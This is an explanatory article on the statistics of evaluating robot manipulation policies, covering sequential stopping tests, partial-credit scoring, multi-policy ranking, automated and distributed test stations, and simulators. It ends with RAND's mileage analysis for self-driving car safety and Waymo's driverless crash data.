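|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 17–23 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8–14 | 8–13 |
| Placing a carrot, more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
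| Placing a carrot, two models | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Spoon on towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Aubergine in basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 417 | 225 |

The towel comparison used a two-armed robot and two checkpoints from one training run, the second with eight times as much training as the first. The three tests would have reached a decision after 17 to 23 of the 50 trials. The spill comparison ran a single policy in two settings. It passed 80% of trials with a towel and mug like those in its training data, and 28% with a different towel and a taller mug. The tests would have detected this difference after 7 to 14 trials. In both cases, the researchers applied the tests to recorded results after running all 50 trials, so the savings are hypothetical.

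The carrot comparisons had much smaller gaps. They used two publicly available models, Octo and OpenVLA, in a toy kitchen. When a fifth of trials included distracting objects, Octo's success rate was 68% and OpenVLA's was 76%. Octo's rate was 59% when two fifths of trials included them. None of the tests had reached a decision after 100 trials per policy.

To find out how many trials would have been enough, Snyder and colleagues treated the measured rates as the true ones and simulated an idealised test that is given both rates in advance. At 200 trials per policy, even this test detected the gap only about half the time, and it needed 500 to detect it about 80% of the time. The ordinary sample-size formula gives similar numbers, 445 for the first comparison and 491 for the second. If each trial takes five minutes including the reset, running 500 trials of each policy takes about 83 hours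 in total.

Sequential testing saves the most time when the gap between two policies is large, which is also when a comparison needs the fewest trials. Stopping early can spare the tester unnecessary trials once a 36-point gap is obvious, but an 8-point gap still takes hundreds of trials to detect.

The researchers stopped one physical experiment early. They had planned up to 200 trials of each policy, but when they checked the results at 150, all the statistical tests had already reached a decision. The two policies had success rates of 61% and 83%. STEP would have stopped after 61 trials and SAVI after 132. The researchers did not use this experiment to judge the models because a software fault had kept the policies' rotation commands from reaching the arm, but the fault does not affect the comparison between stopping rules.

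The main claim for STEP, that it reduces trials by up to 32%, comes from the three simulated tasks. Snyder and colleagues wanted to show that a small version of Octo beat a larger one on all three, and they allowed a 1% error rate on each to keep the total at or below 3%. STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, against 554 for SAVI and 578 for Lai. All of its advantage over Lai came from stacking cubes, where the larger model never succeeded and the normal approximation is poor.

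Those totals depend on the chance order of successes in one set of recordings. For each task, the researchers also generated 400 random sequences with the same success rates. On average, STEP needed 499 trials, SAVI 606 and Lai 672. STEP therefore typically saved 18% of trials compared with SAVI and 26% compared with Lai. These figures are a better guide for a tester than the 32%.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

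STEP's guarantee holds only up to a maximum number of trials chosen beforehand. If a laboratory sets the maximum at 100 and has no decision by then, it cannot continue to 150 under the same guarantee. A test valid at any stopping time, such as SAVI, lets the tester continue for as long as the robot is available, and even resume a month later.

This flexibility makes the test less sensitive when the gap is small. The false positive rate must stay below α even if the trials go on forever, so the test reserves part of its error allowance for trials no laboratory will run. In simulations of 10-point gaps with a maximum of 500 trials, SAVI detected the difference noticeably less often than STEP when the success rates were near 50%.

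A tester using STEP can avoid running out of trials by setting a high maximum, but this spreads the allowance more thinly and delays decisions. In the random sequences based on the towel task, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 increased STEP's average from 19 trials to 28. SAVI's average was 21 whatever the maximum. STEP is therefore better when the policies perform similarly and robot time is strictly limited, while SAVI suits a laboratory that expects a large gap between the policies or doesn't know how much robot time it will have.

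### Giving credit for unfinished tasks

Both tests record only whether the robot succeeded. A policy that completes 90% of a task scores zero, the same as one that never moves, so a trial in which both fail adds nothing to the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a test that accepts any score between 0 and 1 and remains valid whenever testers stop.

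N-SCORE keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates it:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the baseline's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly X reacts. The tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false positive rate.

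X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fraction ξ of their current money on the new policy in each trial. If that policy is no better than the baseline, the bets do not make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Because this limit covers all the trials together, the tester can check X after every one.

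If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 to the baseline's 0.4 in every pair of trials, X grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. But if, with the same ξ, the new policy passes one trial that the baseline fails and then fails one that the baseline passes, X is multiplied by 1.5 and then by 0.5, so it loses a quarter of its value although each policy has passed one trial. A larger ξ makes X grow faster when the new policy is clearly better, but shrink more when the results alternate. N-SCORE chooses ξ before each pair of trials, using the scores so far to estimate which value will make X grow fastest. A poor estimate delays the decision but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

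Snyder and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. Their proof instead limits the chance that the test declares the policy better when it is not. If a laboratory tries many useless changes, most of its declared improvements can therefore still be false.

The test was applied to recorded trials from a Toyota multi-task study to compare policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned against policies trained from scratch on a single task. Each comparison covered five tasks. Before testing, researchers had listed subtasks that earned partial credit, giving each task six to eight possible scores. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies combined. If a method reached no decision on a task, the total includes all of that task's trials. The table also includes WSR, an older method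 for estimating averages that accepts partial credit too.

| Setting | Fixed plan | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit | WSR, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 | 260 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 | 604 |

The paper's savings of up to 70% over fixed plans and 50% over pass-or-fail sequential tests are from simulation. On physical robots, N-SCORE saved 43% and 24% respectively. WSR did slightly better on those tasks, so the savings there came more from using scores and stopping early than from how N-SCORE chooses ξ. When given only pass-or-fail results, N-SCORE needed more trials than STEP.

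N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on continuous scores from RoboArena, a shared benchmark in which several institutions test the same robot policies. N-SCORE separated four policies in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them.

Partial credit can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy finishes the task in 60% of trials and does nothing in the rest, while another always completes 80% of the steps but never finishes. The second has the higher average score, and N-SCORE would correctly identify it as better by that measure, but a customer who wants the towel folded would prefer the first. Partial-credit scoring can also take more tester time, because someone has to list the subtasks and check which ones the robot completed.

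### Ranking many policies

Developers often compare more than two policies. A full ranking of 7 policies involves 21 pairs, and a ranking of 15 involves 105. If a tester ran 21 independent tests at the 5% level between equally good policies, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be 66%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to control the overall error rate. It divides the allowed error rate equally among the pairs of policies, so with a 10% limit and 21 pairs, each test gets about 0.48%. In N-SCORE, this raises the evidence needed for a decision from 10 to 210. If the evidence grows by a steady percentage with each trial, reaching 210 takes about 2.3 times as many trials as reaching 10.

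*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this burden by reusing the error budget of pairs that the test has already decided. It uses N-SCORE for each pair and arranges the pairs in a graph whose links show where each pair's budget goes after a decision. In the paper's example, with three policies and a 30% budget, each of the three pairs starts with 10%. When the test decides the first pair, its 10% is split equally between the other two, which then have 15% each. When it decides the second, the last pair gets the full 30%. The reuse is safe because a correct decision uses none of the budget, and errors after a first false decision do not raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one error.

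The tester can also use prior information, such as simulator results, to give pairs different starting budgets. If dᵢ is the predicted gap for pair i, its share of the budget is proportional to e^(γdᵢ), where γ controls how much the prediction counts. With a total budget of 10%, a γ of 10 and predicted gaps of 30, 10 and 5 points, the starting budgets are 8.2%, 1.1% and 0.7%. The pair with the largest predicted gap gets the most because the tester is likely to reach a decision on it quickly, and its budget then passes to the harder pairs.

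When γ is zero, the method ignores the prediction and treats all pairs equally at the start. At the other extreme, it gives the whole budget to one pair at a time, starting with the pair predicted to be easiest. This is fastest if the test can decide every pair, but the method gets stuck when it reaches two policies that are too close to separate.

An inaccurate prediction can waste trials but does not raise the family-wise error rate, as long as the tester fixes the starting budgets and the links before the trials begin. The method updates one copy of the graph during testing to help choose trials, and applies the original copy to all the results at the end.

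AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next. A pair's test can use only as many trials as its less-tested policy has had, so the method favours the less-tested policy in an undecided pair with a large error budget. This preference is weak in the published formula, which makes the probability of choosing a policy proportional to e raised to that pair's error budget. With a total error budget of 0.1, no policy can be more than about 11% more likely to run next than any other. Badithela and colleagues say AnyRank needs fewer trials than Bonferroni because it reuses the error budget.

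### How much AnyRank saves

The claim that AnyRank needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials comes from a comparison on four RoboArena policies, with 20 earlier trials of each as the prior information. The researchers counted how many recorded trials AnyRank and a sequential version of the Bonferroni correction each needed for a complete ranking. Both methods could stop early, so the 50% reduction is in addition to what early stopping saves.

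The savings on artificial data were smaller. With up to 5,000 trials per policy, AnyRank ranked five policies in 1,554 trials and Bonferroni in 1,683, a saving of 8%. With ten policies, AnyRank took 3,259 trials and Bonferroni 5,191, a saving of 37%. With 15 or 20 policies, neither method could rank every pair.

Prior information made little difference to the number of trials needed. For one towel-folding task, a video model predicted what the robot would do, and its scores correlated strongly (0.89) with the policies' real performance. Using its predictions reduced the trials needed from 204 to 195. On a carrot task where the correlation was only 0.18, the predictions slightly increased the number of trials.

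AnyRank also leaves policies tied when the evidence is too weak to rank them. After 5,106 trials of seven RoboArena policies, it left the top five tied, with average scores ranging from 40% to 46%. RoboArena's own leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which calculates each policy's strength from evaluators' preferences between pairs of policies. This model always gives a complete order, but for these seven policies the order changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials.

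More trials do not always correct a Bradley–Terry ranking. Badithela and colleagues give the example of one policy that always scores 0.8 or 0.9 and another that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but the second wins 70% of their head-to-head trials. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the second policy higher, and the statistical confidence in that order grows as trials accumulate. This is a mistake if the aim is to rank policies by average score, as AnyRank does, but a tester may reasonably prefer the policy that finishes the job more often.

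To check the family-wise error rate, Badithela and colleagues simulated 200 rankings of five policies, two of them equally good. AnyRank falsely separated those two in 4.5% of the simulations, within the 5% error budget. The guarantee in the main experiments is slightly weaker than it appears. Each pair of policies is tested in both directions, and each test uses the pair's full error budget, so the chance of falsely separating two exactly equal policies could be twice the stated rate. The researchers consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, and a tester who disagrees can halve the error budget.

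### When trials are not independent

STEP, N-SCORE and AnyRank all assume that trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that one trial's result does not affect the next and every trial draws its situation from the same mix. This assumption fails in real laboratories when someone bumps a camera, the afternoon light changes or the gripper wears down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

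If a tester runs one policy's trials in the morning and the other's in the afternoon, a change in the light can look like a difference between the policies. Snyder and colleagues randomised the order of trials in their STEP experiments so that such changes would affect both policies equally. Where possible, they also had different people demonstrate the tasks and evaluate the robot. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robots, recommends reporting when the trials took place and how the starting conditions relate to those used in training.

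Badithela and colleagues looked for gradual changes in the success of 34 policies and found no significant ones. Some of those policies had 50 trials or fewer, so the check could easily have missed a small change.

Laboratories also reuse starting positions. The 50 towel trials used five positions ten times each, so the result is more reliable for those positions than for towels in general. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, similarly argues that claims about unfamiliar objects should be judged by how many objects the researchers tried.

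Early stopping can make this problem worse. If the tester had run all ten trials from one towel position before moving to the next, a test that stopped after 19 trials would have covered only two of the five positions. If the order of positions is randomised, an early decision is likely to draw on most of them. Randomising cannot cover conditions that arise only after the test ends, so a tester who stops after one morning does not learn how the policies perform in afternoon light.

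## Robot trials and the people who run them

A stopping rule reduces the number of trials in a comparison, but someone still has to set up, watch and grade the trials that remain. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a laboratory does this work carefully. Its recorded trials are the Toyota data later used to test N-SCORE and AnyRank.

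Researchers at Toyota Research Institute tested whether learning many tasks first makes a robot better at a particular one. They trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks, and compared the copies with policies trained on only one task. The comparison took 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. For each task and condition, they ran each policy 50 times on real robots or 200 times in simulation.

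The operators ran the real trials in bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement of objects, so changes in lighting affected all the policies about equally. The operator did not know which policy was in control. Between runs, the operator restored the arrangement by moving objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. This slowed each trial, and operators still sometimes misplaced an object, left one out or used a similar but wrong one.

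Scenes with many objects, soft objects or food were hard to restore, and some actions cannot be undone. In one task, which can take three minutes, the robot cores an apple, halves it, slices one half, wipes the knife and puts it away. Testing two policies 50 times each on this task can use up 100 apples and five hours of robot movement, and the operator has to clean up and reset the scene after each trial.

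Operators graded long tasks by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had sheathed the knife. A separate group then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, some of them from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of cases, and about individual questions in 6.3%. For a policy that passes half of its 50 trials, the margin of error from chance alone is about 14 percentage points either way, so the small number of trials was a much bigger problem than grading errors.

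*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing the robot model OpenVLA against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human work, or about 2.4 minutes per trial. At that rate, 1,800 trials would take 72 hours. If each trial took ten minutes, which is plausible for long tasks with carefully matched scenes, they would take 300 hours.

This cost also affects how researchers respond to mistakes. After the Toyota tests, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials was too expensive, so they tested a corrected model only in simulation, on tasks from its training data. The correction made little difference under normal conditions but improved performance when lighting, textures and camera positions changed. Its effect on the real-robot results is unknown.

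### Stations that run without a person

AutoEval, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, automates grading trials and resetting the scene, the two jobs that take most of an operator's time. A user submits a policy to a queue, and the station runs it, detects whether it succeeded, resets the scene and starts the next trial.

To grade trials, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune a model to answer yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the drawer is open. It needs about 1,000 example images, which a person can collect in under ten minutes by steering the robot remotely. For resets, they record about 100 demonstrations of someone undoing the task with the robot, which takes less than two hours, and fine-tune a general robot policy to copy them. Another model checks whether the reset worked, and the system tries again if it didn't. If several attempts fail, or a motor does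 not restart, the system messages a person on call.

In one 24-hour run, an AutoEval station completed about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer, and a person had to step in three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the station would lose about five hours a day waiting for help, mostly at night. They count one minute of human work per visit, or three minutes in total, compared with about 16 hours for a person running the same trials. They base their claim that AutoEval saves more than 99% of human time on this comparison.

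That figure leaves out the one to three hours of human effort needed to set up a new task, as well as the inconvenience of being on call. If setup takes three hours and the station runs for one day, the saving is about 81%. By the same estimates, a station has to run for 9 to 27 days before the total saving reaches 99%. The saving is still large for a laboratory that repeats the same tests for months, but smaller for one that needs a new task every week.

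The researchers checked the scores against tests run by people, using six policies on up to five tasks, with 50 automatic trials of each combination. The average correlation was 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They also measured how badly the station misordered the policies. For each policy, they took the largest true gap in success rate between it and any policy the station ranked on the wrong side of it. The average was 0.015, so the station's ranking mistakes involved policies whose success rates were very close.

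Success rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If the detector passed an extra 10% of trials for every policy, the correlation would not change. Errors that affect some policies more than others are worse, because they can change the ranking. Suppose the detector accepts a drawer that is nearly closed. A policy that usually stops a centimetre short would get a score that is much too high, while one that either closes the drawer fully or misses it would get the right score.

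The researchers reviewed 50 trials of putting a toy aubergine in a sink and found three in which the reset had failed and the detector recorded a success that the policy had not achieved. Such errors may be more common for good policies, since a policy that never moves the aubergine leaves nothing to reset.

AutoEval also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and reports only the trials without motor failures. This seems fair when the hardware is at fault, but many of the motor failures in the aubergine test happened because the arm hit the scene hard. If a policy often does this, the results could leave out some of its worst trials. AutoEval's reports include the number of motor failures, which a developer would want to see next to the success rate before deployment.

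Running a robot all day can also skew its scores. One station tested the same policy 450 times over about 11 hours. Scores were stable for the first eight hours, then fell as the inexpensive arm's motors overheated. A second policy tested in those last hours would have looked worse than it was. Zhou and colleagues now stop the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

AutoEval is best at adding trials of a task that a laboratory already tests. It runs tabletop tasks, records only success or failure, and cannot yet vary the lighting, camera angle or surrounding objects in a controlled way. A day of 850 trials with one drawer gives a precise success rate for that drawer but little information about other kitchens.

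### Dividing the trials between laboratories

Testing in many places requires more people, and *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among them. In its first experiment, evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. A central server picked two policies at random and sent the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers running them. The evaluator then set up any scene and wrote any instruction they liked, and ran both policies from the same starting position.

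After each pair of trials, the evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which one was better and explained why. The two trials had to match each other, but an evaluator in Texas didn't have to reproduce a kitchen in Montreal. Matching only within pairs avoids much of the work that took up the Toyota operators' time, and each comparison adds a new situation.

RoboArena turns the preferences into a ranking with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their strengths, written θ. Atreya and colleagues add the difficulty of the task, because two policies may look equally good on a task that is trivial or impossible for both. They assume that tasks fall into a few hidden groups and calculate

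P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ))

Here νₜ is the share of tasks in group t, τₜ is their difficulty, and ψ is an adjustment for a policy that is unusually good or bad at that group. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each term is in effect the chance that A can do the task and B cannot. If A's strength is 1 and B's is 0, with no adjustments, this chance is 37% for a task of difficulty 0 and 5% for one of difficulty 4. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the preferences alone, without anyone labelling the tasks.

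To check RoboArena's preference-based ranking, the evaluators also ran the five policies left out of each comparison on the same task. This brought the total for the 612 comparisons to 4,284 trials, and the researchers ranked the policies by their average progress across all of them. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking.

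This comparison favours RoboArena because its preferences and the reference ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators. Two sevenths of the reference trials were also the trials that produced the preferences. The conventional test had to predict results in scenes it had not included. That is a weakness of a test with few scenes, but a fairer check would use new scenes and new laboratories for the reference.

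In RoboArena, an evaluator who runs one comparison earns a credit for one comparison of their own policy elsewhere. A laboratory therefore puts in about as many hours as before but gets results from many more places. Some institutions also donate comparisons to researchers without a robot. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to stop it if it might damage the robot.

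Distributed testing introduces errors through the choice of tasks and the evaluators' judgement. If most evaluators like to test picking and placing, a policy good at opening doors will rank too low for a customer who needs doors opened. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. These preferences can be useful information, but they make the ranking partly a measure of taste. Badithela and colleagues object that such a ranking can contradict the average scores. Atreya and colleagues did not study what happens if someone submits false preferences.

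The 612 comparisons also came from only seven institutions. If one laboratory's camera position suits a particular policy, that policy has an advantage in every comparison it enters there. Running both policies in the same place removes only the differences that affect them equally, so this advantage remains. A tester who wants to know why one policy did better would still need a controlled experiment, because RoboArena's evaluators change the objects, lighting and instructions all at once.

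### Choosing the next experiment

A laboratory with ten policies and 50 tasks has 500 combinations to test, which takes 1,500 trials if each is run three times. The results of many trials may be predictable from others, since a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses such similarities to decide which trials to run.

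Anwar and colleagues train a surrogate model, a small neural network that predicts the outcome of every combination of policy and task from the results so far. They represent each task by a set of numbers derived from its written description. Ordinary language models give nouns too much weight for this purpose, so the numbers for opening a door and closing a door are similar. The researchers therefore give the verb most of the weight. They had no equivalent description for policies, so they used random labels.

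The next trial should be one whose result would improve the model's predictions. To find it, the method makes ten predictions for each combination, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much they disagree. Suppose five predictions give a robot a 10% chance of success and five give it 90%. The average is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty. Each individual prediction has only 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain from a trial is the difference, 0.53 bits. If all ten predictions are 50%, the outcome is just as uncertain, but the expected gain is zero because the predictions already agree on the success rate.

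Changing tasks takes time because someone has to fetch new objects or even move to a different robot. The method therefore divides the gain by a penalty:

score = expected gain / (λ × cost of switching + 1)

where λ controls how much the cost matters. With λ at 1 and a switching cost of 3, the gain of 0.53 bits falls to a score of 0.13. A trial worth 0.2 bits on the current task has no switching cost and would come first. After choosing a combination, the tester runs it three times, adds the results and retrains the model. One choice in ten is random, which protects against a model that is confidently wrong.

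Anwar and colleagues tried this on recorded results from two sets of real-robot tests and on simulated tasks. For a given cost, choosing trials by expected gain usually estimated the average performance of each combination of policy and task better than choosing at random. It was only slightly better at predicting the full range of outcomes, and not consistently. On the real-robot data, choosing a task and running every policy on it, as many laboratories already do, was generally more efficient than choosing individual combinations, which led to more switching.

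The task descriptions helped most in a set of 81 tasks that mainly varied the object the robot had to pick up, and much less in the 29 OpenVLA tasks, which had less in common. The evidence from the 81 tasks is limited because the original researchers tested each policy only once per task, so the "true" result was a single trial. No one used the method to direct a live experiment, and the switching costs were the researchers' own estimates.

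A surrogate model can make a tester too confident about combinations that nobody has run. If a policy handles mugs, bottles and cans, the model will probably predict that it can handle a drinking glass, even if the camera has trouble seeing glass. One wrong prediction among 500 combinations has little effect on the average, but it matters to a customer who needs the robot to handle a glass. Surrogate models are therefore better suited to comparing policies during development than to showing that a policy has no serious gaps.

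Active offline policy selection has the narrower aim of finding the best of many candidate policies with a few live trials. It starts with logs of what earlier policies did and what happened next. A statistical method uses these logs to estimate how well each candidate would perform, without running any of them. The algorithm takes the estimates as starting guesses and treats policies as similar if they choose similar actions in the logged situations. It then runs the candidate with the most promising combination of a high estimate and high uncertainty. The result also changes the estimates for similar candidates, so one trial can rule out several poor policies.

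The estimates are least reliable for a candidate that behaves in a new way, because the logs contain no outcomes for actions that no earlier policy took. If such a policy starts with a very low estimate, the algorithm may never run a live trial of it. Even simple uses of logged data can mislead. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each policy's actions matched recorded human demonstrations, which takes no robot time, and found that this measure predicted success on the real robot poorly.

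### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator can run trials all night in parallel, reset a scene instantly and determine the outcome from its own data. The Toyota researchers ran 26 simulated trials for every real one and used only simulation for some questions, including how performance grows with the amount of training data. Simulation also took human time, because people had to record 45 hours of demonstrations in the simulator, about 7,300 of them, to make the policies work there.

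Three of the Toyota tasks had both real and simulated tests under normal conditions. Real and simulated success rates differed widely for two of them, moving a kiwi fruit to the centre of a table and turning a mug the right way up. The table shows the rates for those two. In the last column, a real trial counts as a failure if the robot had not finished within the simulator's time limit.

| Task | Policy's training | Simulator | Real robot | Real robot, simulator's time limit |
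|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | One task only | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi | Many tasks | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi | Many tasks, then fine-tuned | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Mug | One task only | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug | Many tasks | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug | Many tasks, then fine-tuned | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

Part of the gap came from the rules for ending a trial. Operators let a real robot continue as long as it was making progress, so it could do the wrong task first and then the right one. The simulator stopped every trial at a fixed time. Applying the same time limit to real and simulated trials nearly closes the gap for the fine-tuned policy on the mug task.

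It does not explain the kiwi results, where the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and 9% of simulated ones. In the simulator, this policy often failed to start moving, which almost never happened on the real robot. A developer who used the simulator to screen policies for this task might have rejected the best one. On the mug task, the multi-task policy did better than the single-task one in the simulator, but did worse on the real robot with either time limit.

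Zhou and colleagues found similar problems with SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates photographs of real test scenes. It predicted performance well for opening a drawer. But one policy, Open-π₀, did very poorly at putting the simulated aubergine in the sink, although it usually succeeded with the real one. The size of the error depended on the policy, so testers could not correct for it by adding the same number of points to every policy's score. The cloth-folding task had no simulated version because the software could not model soft objects.

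A learned world model replaces the simulator's hand-written physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next video frames from the robot's actions. Objects such as towels no longer have to be modelled by hand, but the network may predict plausible images of things that would not happen. Agreement with reality again varies by task. In the AnyRank experiments, the video model agreed well with reality on towel folding but poorly on the carrot task.

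The safest way to combine simulated trials with real ones is to let the simulator influence only the order of the real tests, as AnyRank does, because misleading simulator results then only waste robot time. A laboratory can save more robot time by counting the simulated results as evidence, using an estimator that corrects many simulated scores with a few real ones. To do this, it has to run some of the same policies from the same starting scenes in the simulator and on the robot. The Toyota team had such paired trials for its kiwi and mug tasks because operators copied the starting arrangements from the simulator. The correction is less certain when there are fewer real trials, and a correction measured on older policies may be wrong for a new one that fails in a different way.

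## Self-driving cars: testing for rare crashes

A few dozen trials are enough to show a laboratory robot's weaknesses because it fails often. But fatal road crashes are so rare that a test fleet of self-driving cars could drive for years without one, even if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A company therefore has to estimate the cars' fatal crash rate before releasing them, possibly without having observed a fatal crash.

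### The mileage calculation of 2016

In their 2016 report *Driving to Safety* for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States, where 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The 3/n rule from the first section gives the required test distance if each mile counts as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the car must drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 / 100 million)).

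Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. Test cars at the time almost always had a trained operator at the wheel, ready to take over. The test would therefore take 11 million hours of operator time, enough to employ about 440 people full-time for 12.5 years. At $30 an hour, their wages would total $330 million. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

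Cars at least as safe as the average human driver would also often fail this test. A car exactly that safe has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 22% for a car with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's lower rate, the distance needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is

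n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

For a car that causes 20% fewer deaths, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. The imagined fleet would need 518 years to drive that far, and its operators would spend some 450 million hours at the wheel. With 5 billion miles, the test would detect the improvement only half the time. If the car causes only 5% fewer deaths, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles. The table gives the distances for deaths and for two outcomes that are more common.

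| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

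Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and they expected it to keep changing. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds no improvement since 2014, with the rate staying between about 1.1 and 1.4. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required distance drops from 275 million miles to 224 million, still far more than any test before release covers. The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the test. Developers update the software many times in 12.5 years, and strictly speaking, each update that changes how the car drives restarts the count of miles.

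RAND said in later testimony that a short driving test like the one people take for a licence can show basic driving skills but cannot assess safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need simulations, focused tests of hardware and software, and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars released before they match human drivers might improve faster and save more lives overall, but their crashes in the meantime could turn the public against the whole industry.

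### Driverless miles since then

When RAND published its report, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo had earlier reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take about 16 months to cover 275 million miles and more than 50 years to cover 11 billion.

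All these miles were driven during deployment, so they could not have informed the decision to start the service. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), companies commonly start a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expand if nothing surprising happens. Companies then don't have to pay operators to sit at the wheel, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence is gathered.

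The mileage also does not meet RAND's condition of no deaths. *Data*, a 2026 news report on Waymo in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling into the road and being hit by another car. The human benchmark includes every death regardless of blame, so this one counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. At the 2013 rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. Even if there was only one death in the Waymo miles, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million, so deaths alone cannot yet show that the cars are safer.

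This comparison is slightly unfair to self-driving cars because of how national statistics count deaths. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the statistics record one death over the miles of both vehicles. If a Waymo car and a human driver collide and one person dies, the Waymo fleet's rate includes one death over only the fleet's own miles. Crash rates have the same problem. Waymo calculates that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the higher number.

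Less severe outcomes provide much stronger evidence because there are more of them. In the 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by its human benchmark. Its rate of crashes with any injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in RAND's calculation. After only 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the benchmark predicted 117. A count of 34 typically varies by about 6 through chance, which is very unlikely to explain a gap of 83.

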